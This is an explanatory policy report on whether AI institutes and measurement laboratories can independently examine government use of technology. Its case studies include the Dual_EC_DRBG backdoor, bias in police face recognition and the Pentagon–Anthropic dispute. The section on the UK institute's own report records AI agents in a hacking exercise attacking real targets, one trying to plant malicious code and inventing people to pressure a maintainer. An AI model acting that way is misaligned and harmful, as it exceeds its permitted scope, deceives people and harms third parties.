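A watchdog can reduce the problem by choosing at random what to inspect. If inspectors pick 300 of an agency's searches at random and find none that broke the rules, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 of all its searches did. The British commissioner's inspectors already take random samples of the reasons that MI5 officers record for examining bulk phone and internet data. In 2019 they found those reasons were of a good standard. That same year they learned that MI5 had lost track of where some of its data was. The samples could not have shown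 this because they covered officers' reasons for examining the data, not what happened to it afterwards.

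## Whether a measurement agency can stay independent of its security partners

NIST, which houses the US centre, and its predecessor have consulted the NSA on cryptography since the 1970s. NIST has also tested face-recognition software of the kind that police and border agencies buy, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested software that the police already use. These laboratories, whose record includes one bad failure, are more like the AI institutes than an inspector general is, because their staff are scientists and engineers who report test results.

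### A standard with a possible trapdoor

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which has to be a random number so that nobody else can guess it. To make such numbers, most systems use a formula to stretch a small secret, called the state, into a long stream that looks random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four of these formulas. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It used two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. This is quick to do, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on a well-chosen curve. P equals eQ for some whole number e, but someone who has only P and Q cannot feasibly find e.

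At each step the formula takes a secret number r from its state. It multiplies Q by r to produce the output and P by r to produce the next state. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that someone who knew e could get from the output to the next state:

e × (rQ) = r × (eQ) = rP

The trick works the same way with ordinary numbers. If Q is 7 and P is 35, then e is 5. If r is 12, the output is 84 and the next state is 420. An eavesdropper who sees 84 and knows e can multiply them to get 420 without learning r. Anyone can find e here by dividing 35 by 7, but on the curve the only person likely to know it is whoever chose the constants, who could have picked Q and e first and calculated P from them.

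The real formula releases only one coordinate of the point rQ, without the first 16 bits, so an eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities and see which correctly predicts the next output. A computer can do this easily. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for this, and many systems send that much unencrypted while setting up a secure connection.

### Warnings that NIST set aside

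NIST had several chances to remove the formula. An industry committee that writes standards for financial services drafted it first, with NIST and the NSA taking part. In October 2004, NIST staff asked Cygnacom, a company involved in the work, where the constants came from. Cygnacom answered that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005, committee members knew a trapdoor was possible.

A separate problem emerged in 2006, when researchers showed that the output was slightly biased. Dropping more bits from each output would have fixed this, and would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. The NSA maintained that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted that.

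Shumow and Ferguson presented the weakness at a cryptography conference in August 2007 but did not claim that it was deliberate. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the finding to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the formula. This was a poor answer, because anyone who knew the number would have been unlikely to tell NIST.

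NIST let users generate their own constants but discouraged it in the standard, and a product had to include the original P and Q to pass NIST's testing. More than 50 certified software and hardware products included the formula. NIST did not change the design, partly because the Defense Department was already using it.

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden describing an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed it from the draft of its revised standard. Nobody has publicly produced the secret number, so the case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped its support once outsiders found the potential trapdoor, and called its failure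 to do so "regrettable".

The design was dangerous whether or not the NSA ever exploited it. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers reverse-engineered the software and discovered that intruders had replaced the constant Q with their own.

### What the reviewers said about the NSA

NIST asked an outside advisory board, its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts and published their individual assessments with its own conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The experts included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, and Edward Felten, whom the Trump administration later fired from the privacy board. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the formula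 contained an NSA trapdoor, and Rivest was almost certain of it.

Felten also believed that NIST had acted in good faith and had deferred to the NSA. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialists on its staff at the time, so its cryptographers worked mainly on the formulas they understood and trusted the NSA with the elliptic-curve one. NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to include a formula that could have one.

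Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, was less sure that NIST had acted in good faith. He concluded that NIST had been negligent but said he could not tell whether it had been complicit, because he had not seen the original documents. Nobody from the NSA attended the panel's one full-day meeting, and NIST could not give the experts its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, a process outside NIST's control. The experts examining whether NIST relied too heavily on the NSA therefore had to wait for the NSA to release the evidence.

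The advisory board recommended that NIST hire more specialists, hold open competitions for new standards where possible, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, when NIST had only a handful. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other standard, and to treat a refusal to answer as a reason to replace the standards the NSA had influenced. Ellen Richey, the chief risk officer at Visa, proposed treating the NSA like any participant with a conflict of interest. NIST would record what the agency contributed, have someone else review it, and could exclude the agency from the final decision on its own proposals.

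None of them wanted NIST to stop listening to the NSA altogether, and the history of an earlier standard shows why. In the 1970s the NSA influenced the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and governments used for decades. It supplied changes to the standard's internal tables without explaining them, and many researchers suspected sabotage. They later worked out that the changes protected the code against a form of attack they had not yet discovered. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the code easier to break by trying every possible key. NIST's predecessor did not have the expertise to tell which of these changes strengthened the standard and which weakened it.

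A 2002 law on the security of government computers also required NIST to consult the NSA. Representative Alan Grayson proposed removing this requirement, and the advisory board asked NIST's leaders to seek changes wherever it interfered with independent work. NIST must still consult the NSA but does not have to obey it. An agreement from 1989, however, had come close to giving the NSA a veto. It required a joint group to review NIST's technical work on security before publication. Either side could take a dispute to the defense and commerce secretaries, and NIST could not act until they had settled it. A new agreement in 2010 dropped the dispute procedure but kept the review.

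NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response, and it finalised new procedures in March 2016. It also began requiring its standards to acknowledge all NSA contributions. These changes would make it harder for the NSA to slip a suspicious constant into a public standard. They would do less to safeguard the secret hacking benchmark that the NSA now helps build for AI models, because outside cryptographers found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG by reading its published formula, and they can't inspect a secret benchmark in the same way.

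### NIST's study of face recognition

NIST has been much more willing to publish bad news about face recognition. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. NIST did the study as part of its own long-running testing programme and published the results itself, with more than 1,200 pages of charts.

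The researchers found that false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as frequent for some groups as for others. With good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. A program that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans might wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of West Africans. With mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

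Misses, in which the software fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, varied much less, usually by a factor below three. The pattern also had exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, and the researchers could not detect any difference in false positives between groups in search software from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC.

The study's findings were unwelcome to many people who sold or used the technology, but they included no criticism of any particular police force. The study tested prototype algorithms that companies had chosen to submit, some of which may never have gone on sale. It left out surveillance video and did not test how officers choose among the faces a search returns. Grother and colleagues advised anyone running such a system to "know their algorithm", preferably by testing it on their own images.

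NIST had no power to make a police force do this. In January 2020, three weeks after the study came out, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft because software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a picture from a shop's camera. It took a lawsuit, settled in 2024, to make the city ban arrests based on face-recognition results alone.

### The National Physical Laboratory and the Police National Database

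The British test came closer to what a monitor of state use of AI would do, because it examined software that the police were using. Officers search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, comparing a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office bought the search software, made by Cognitec. The department also commissioned the test, with the police's chief scientific adviser, in the winter of 2023, according to its *Summary* (2025).

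The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory photographed faces and searched for them. The pictures showed 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets, and had been collected for an earlier test by London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory mixed them with about 180,000 real custody photographs, then ran 3,513 searches for people in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

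The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was present. When the person was absent, it might return a stranger. To limit this, police can set a threshold, a minimum score for how alike two faces must be. The table gives the share of searches with each result at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned: all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
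|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 in 1,000 searches for a black woman who is not in the database would return a stranger, compared with about one in 1,000 for a white woman. These mistakes harm the stranger rather than the person in the picture, because the stranger could become a suspect. The stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed these mistakes from the test, but the software then missed 13 percent of the black people it should have found and 9 percent of the white people.

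The police have not disclosed their threshold, but the Home Office said that at the setting they used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches. Based on the laboratory's figures, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

### Fourteen months before publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, with a consultation on new laws for face recognition. It described the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances". The following week, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* used internal documents to show that police chiefs had known about the findings since September 2024.

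The National Police Chiefs' Council at first reacted quickly by ordering a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. The complaint had some merit, since some of the lost leads must have been correct. But the council had decided, without telling the public, that the extra leads were worth the extra mistakes about women, young people and ethnic minorities.

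The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

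The Home Office acted on the findings by buying a replacement algorithm that showed no significant differences between groups at usable settings, and the police reissued their training. The Home Office says the laboratory also tested an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. NIST had already singled out Idemia in 2019 as a developer whose search software showed no detectable bias in false positives, so the public American results could have helped a British buyer years earlier.

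The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. It asked the police inspectorate to look into this, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, says that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were still using the old software when the inspectors visited.

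A week before the inspectors reported, the government promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). By then, the laboratory's figures had led to new software, an inspection and a plan for legislation, but most of their influence came after publication.

### The centre that examined Huawei

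GCHQ has supervised a body that published harsh technical findings. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to look for weaknesses in the equipment that the Chinese company sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held high-level British security clearances. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then strengthened GCHQ's supervision and set up an oversight board, which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired. Its members included officials, phone companies and Huawei.

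In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks of using Huawei's equipment. Engineers had found 70 complete copies of a common security program in a single product, spread across four versions, some of them old and known to be unsafe. They also could not confirm that the code Huawei had given them was the code running in British networks. Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had described a year before. But the board did not exaggerate the threat, and attributed the defects to bad engineering, not Chinese government interference.

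Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements. In July 2020 the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers gave new American sanctions as the main reason, so the board's findings were probably not decisive.

The Huawei case shows that engineers can hold clearances, work under GCHQ's supervision and still criticise the company that pays them. It is weaker evidence that they could criticise GCHQ, because a report on Huawei's faults helped GCHQ protect British networks and embarrassed a foreign supplier that many officials already distrusted.

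### Why some criticism came out sooner

Open methods made mistakes easier to catch but did not ensure that anybody corrected them. Outsiders had worked through the mathematics of Dual_EC_DRBG by 2007, yet NIST kept the formula until a leak six years later. Face-recognition tests are also fairly easy to check. Grother and colleagues could point to earlier university studies that had found similar differences between races, and any company that disputed its score could test its own software. The British laboratory published its method too, although a university would need the Metropolitan Police's photographs to repeat the test exactly. Hardly anyone could repeat the work on Huawei, because it depended on the company's confidential code, but the criticism still came out every year.

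Secrecy did the most damage where it hid a fact that outsiders needed. The NSA told NIST that it had generated P and Q in a secure, classified way, which may have been literally true, but nobody could check it. Felten noted that NIST could have chosen fresh constants at random in a public ceremony, which would have settled the matter without revealing anything about the NSA. A watchdog that inspects a random sample of an agency's AI searches could likewise commit publicly to its method beforehand.

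But classification cannot explain the delay in Britain. The face-recognition results were not a state secret, and publishing them would not have helped a criminal much. Unlike the other published findings, they concerned a system that the state itself had bought and was using. NIST's 2019 study covered companies' prototypes, and the Huawei reports covered a foreign supplier. In the NSA's case, admitting the fault would have meant accusing an American intelligence agency of sabotage, and NIST did not remove the formula until Snowden had in effect made that accusation. These are only a few cases, and the Home Office may have wanted to finish the tests and find better software before alarming people. Still, criticism took longest to be published, or to have any effect, where it reflected badly on the state.

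The two laboratories also had different control over their findings. NIST published its own study, whereas the British laboratory was working for the Home Office, which decided when the public would see the report. There is no sign that the Home Office changed the figures, which were very unflattering, and it did not need to, because it could delay their release. Any agreement for an AI institute to test a government system could prevent such delays by fixing a publication date and requiring the institute to send early results to the relevant regulator. If the face-recognition contract had included such a clause, the Information Commissioner's Office could have questioned the police about their threshold in the autumn of 2024, before they lowered it again.

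## What the institutes have said about their own governments' use of AI

The National Physical Laboratory tested police face-recognition software because the Home Office commissioned the work. Nobody seems to have asked either AI institute to do something similar, and neither has published a study of how its own government uses AI for surveillance, war or policing. This lack of studies is hard to interpret because neither institute is responsible for examining those uses.

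### The published record

The AI Security Institute published 97 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026. The US centre's news list at NIST has about 20 items, the oldest from late 2024. The table groups the posts and news items by main subject, as judged from their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | UK institute (97 posts) | US centre (about 20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Named American models | 6 | 1 |
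| Named Chinese models | 2 | 5 |
| Crime | 3 | 0 |
| The institute's own failed test | 3 | 0 |
| How the home government buys AI | 0 | 1 |
| The home government's surveillance, military or police use | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, software, partnerships and other research | 83 | The rest |

The UK institute mostly tests American models because American companies make most of the leading ones. The US centre concentrates on Chinese models. Even in their joint exercise in the summer of 2026, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They found it worse at hacking than the best closed American models.

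A few of the UK institute's other studies are related to government use of AI. In 2025 it examined whether chatbots mislead voters and how AI models persuade people, and a government planning propaganda could learn from both. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI speeds up workplace tasks. But these studies are about models and the people who use them, and none investigates a government body.

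The counts are rough, because a long paper could discuss police use without mentioning it in the summary, and NIST's list omits some of the centre's announcements, including its May 2026 agreements with companies. The AI Security Institute also acknowledges that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It may have examined a government system in secret. That could have helped the officials in charge of the system, but the public would have learned nothing from it.

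### Help with government purchasing

The US centre's purchasing agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), signed on 18 March 2026, is the closest it has come to examining state use. It covers USAi, the platform where federal staff try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre was to help develop ways of measuring how well and how securely models perform the tasks officials give them. The partners also planned tools for agencies to measure a system's performance after adopting it.

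Suppose an immigration office uses a model to summarise asylum interviews. The office could use tools like these to test the model on 200 interviews. Experienced officers would list the important facts in each interview, and the office would count the summaries that leave out at least one. If 30 summaries do, the failure rate is 15 percent, and the office knows that people need to check the summaries.

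That would be knowledge about state use of AI that few agencies have, but the office would be testing itself. The announcement gives the centre no right to see the result and commits no one to publishing it. GSA described the goal as helping agencies to adopt AI "faster, more securely". This is a reasonable aim for a purchasing agency, but it gives the centre no obvious opportunity to advise against a purchase on civil-liberties grounds.

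### The UK institute's report on itself

The UK institute has published one frank account of a government body's failure with AI, and the body was the institute itself.

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents that were supposed to attack a practice network had targeted real people and organisations. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

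The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the exercise. In some runs, staff had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared impossible to the agent without breaking the rules. The institute shut down the tests within an hour of the alert, worked with the hosting site GitHub to clean up, and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October it published two more posts, on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

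This is evidence that an institute inside government will sometimes publish findings that don't flatter the government. However, the institute already held all the evidence, so it did not need GCHQ or the Home Office to hand anything over. The maintainer had also seen the malicious code, so a cover-up might well have failed. The government did not make the institute's staff available for comment, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so journalists had to rely on what the institute had chosen to write.

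The UK Parliament also had trouble reaching the institute. In September 2026 one of its committees complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it was then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, which is not a particularly sensitive subject. The institute had just changed departments and was dealing with the incident, so it may simply have been overloaded. But legislators would be among the most important readers of any report on state use of AI, and they would need to be able to question its writers.

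### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought publicly over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the uses of AI that a monitor would most want to examine. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out hacking operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

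In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that act without a human. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The company also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

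Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. The objection is serious, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

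Courts have ruled differently on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

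On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law from 2018. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November. So far the Pentagon has won on excluding Claude from its own systems but lost on the wider ban.

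Neither institute lists any publications about the dispute, and neither appears to have published an assessment of the technical claims. Officials at either institute may have given private advice or answered a journalist's question.

The US centre was well suited to assess some of those claims. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the government's whole justification in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or back doors, that it could "drift" and get worse, and that Anthropic could disable it during a military operation. The California court found that the government's evidence did not explain how any of this would happen. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than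 any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

The centre looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI models, and it had an agreement to test Anthropic's. A short note from its engineers on whether an installed model can change by itself would have helped both courts, but the Pentagon does not seem to have asked for one. The centre's scientists would also have been contradicting a president who had just publicly denounced Anthropic and was ordering agencies, including their own, to drop the company.

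The dispute also affected the centre's own work. On 27 February GSA suspended all models on USAi from Anthropic, a leading supplier, for reasons unrelated to any test result. Nineteen days later the centre agreed to help improve the evaluation of models on the platform. NIST did not mention the suspension when it announced the agreement.

The UK institute's silence is easier to explain, because the dispute was between another country's government and a company in that country whose cooperation the institute needed.

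The court's account also shows how little anyone outside the Pentagon could see of its use of Claude. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the questions that military users put to Claude, or see the risk scores that a monitoring feature on the government version gave each request. Even if Hegseth had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic could not have checked whether his department kept to them, and the US centre could have done so only if the Pentagon had given it access.

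### The November letter to the prime minister

The UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. He quoted it the next day to the Commons Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

De Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*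 (2026).

The directors put their names to a blunt message for a government that promotes AI, but Burnham had good reason to welcome it. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on principles for controlling AI when Britain led the group in 2027, and the letter gave him expert support. Officials very probably planned the letter together with his speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced his position that humans must always stay in control. His office published the letter about ten minutes after the speech, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter.

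The passages that Burnham and the press quoted are about the technology companies are building, not how British agencies use it. The episode is therefore little guide to how a prime minister would treat an unwelcome letter on, for example, mistakes in MI5's search software. The institute posted the November letter on its own website, so it has a way to reach the public besides Downing Street. Nobody has yet tested whether it could publish a letter there against the prime minister's wishes.

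### What governments disclose about themselves

The public gets some information about state use of AI, but it comes from the agencies that run the systems. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. By December 2024 the agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses. A typical entry gives a system's purpose and stage of development. For systems that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies also had to give details such as how they had managed the risks. The lists have included some uses that civil-liberties groups worry about, such as Homeland Security's face matching for travellers and its tools for immigration officers.

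They leave out much of the rest. Intelligence agencies are exempt, the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses, and other departments can omit AI in national-security systems. The legal definition of such systems cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes those used for intelligence activities, for commanding military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon.

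The exemption depends on what a system is for, so the same software can be exempt in one use and not in another. Suppose the FBI uses one copy of a face-matching program to look for bank robbers and another to look for foreign spies. The first copy belongs in the inventory, but the second probably does not. Someone who reads the entry could easily assume that the FBI uses the program only for ordinary crime.

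Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe how their algorithmic tools work, what data the tools use, who is responsible for them and how staff check their output. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but they were slow to comply, and the public register held only 33 records in January 2025. The rule covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and departments can withhold records or details to protect national security or law enforcement. Publication is voluntary for police forces.

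These registers help most with ordinary public services. A benefits applicant can find out that software helped to sort their claim, and a journalist can ask how well it works. The public has almost no information about secret uses, and even a full record usually contains the agency's own account of the software's accuracy. Neither institute has a standing role in checking the entries, although the US centre's work with GSA could give agencies better figures to put in them.

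### Whether the mandate or the ties explain the silence

The AI Security Institute produces findings for governments to use and is not tasked with investigating them. The US centre's remit does not include oversight of government either. An institute that kept to either mandate would have published nothing about its own government's surveillance, even if it had never had contact with intelligence agencies.

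The institutes of Singapore, Canada and Japan provide a rough check because, on paper, all three are further from the intelligence agencies than the UK institute is. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's belongs to the industry ministry and funds research through a scientific charity and the National Research Council. Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology, although the defence ministry and the national police are among the bodies that guide it.

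None of them appears to have published a study of its own government's surveillance, military or police use of AI either. Japan's institute has written guides for companies on evaluating AI and on attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and the UK institute led the tests on hacking. Canada's has mainly funded research. These bodies are young and small, and some of their work is not public, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, if security ties were the main reason institutes haven't published such studies, we might expect at least one institute with weaker ties to have published one.

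The bodies that do report on government use of AI have been given that job. In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the national police had broken the law by using Clearview AI, a face-recognition service built on billions of photographs from the internet. The police had at first wrongly told the commissioner they were not using it. Since 2023, after the childcare-benefits scandal, the Dutch data-protection authority has published regular reports on the risks of AI and algorithms, including those used by government. Both bodies had a legal duty to examine the state's conduct and powers to demand answers, though neither had more engineers than the UK institute. In both countries, other bodies largely oversee the intelligence agencies.

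The institutes' silence on their own governments' use of AI is very weak evidence that security ties have intimidated them, because the subject is outside their remit and they would have published nothing either way. For the same reason, it is no evidence that the ties are harmless. Better evidence would come from a case in which an institute had both the authority and the facts to publish. If it held back, that would support critics of the ties, and if it published, that would support defenders.

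The mandate and the ties are also harder to separate than this comparison implies. When the two governments turned their institutes further towards security in 2025, they chose both a mandate about outside threats and partners who deal with such threats, probably for the same reasons. Under that mandate, nobody would have started a report on domestic surveillance, so security officials would not have had to suppress one.
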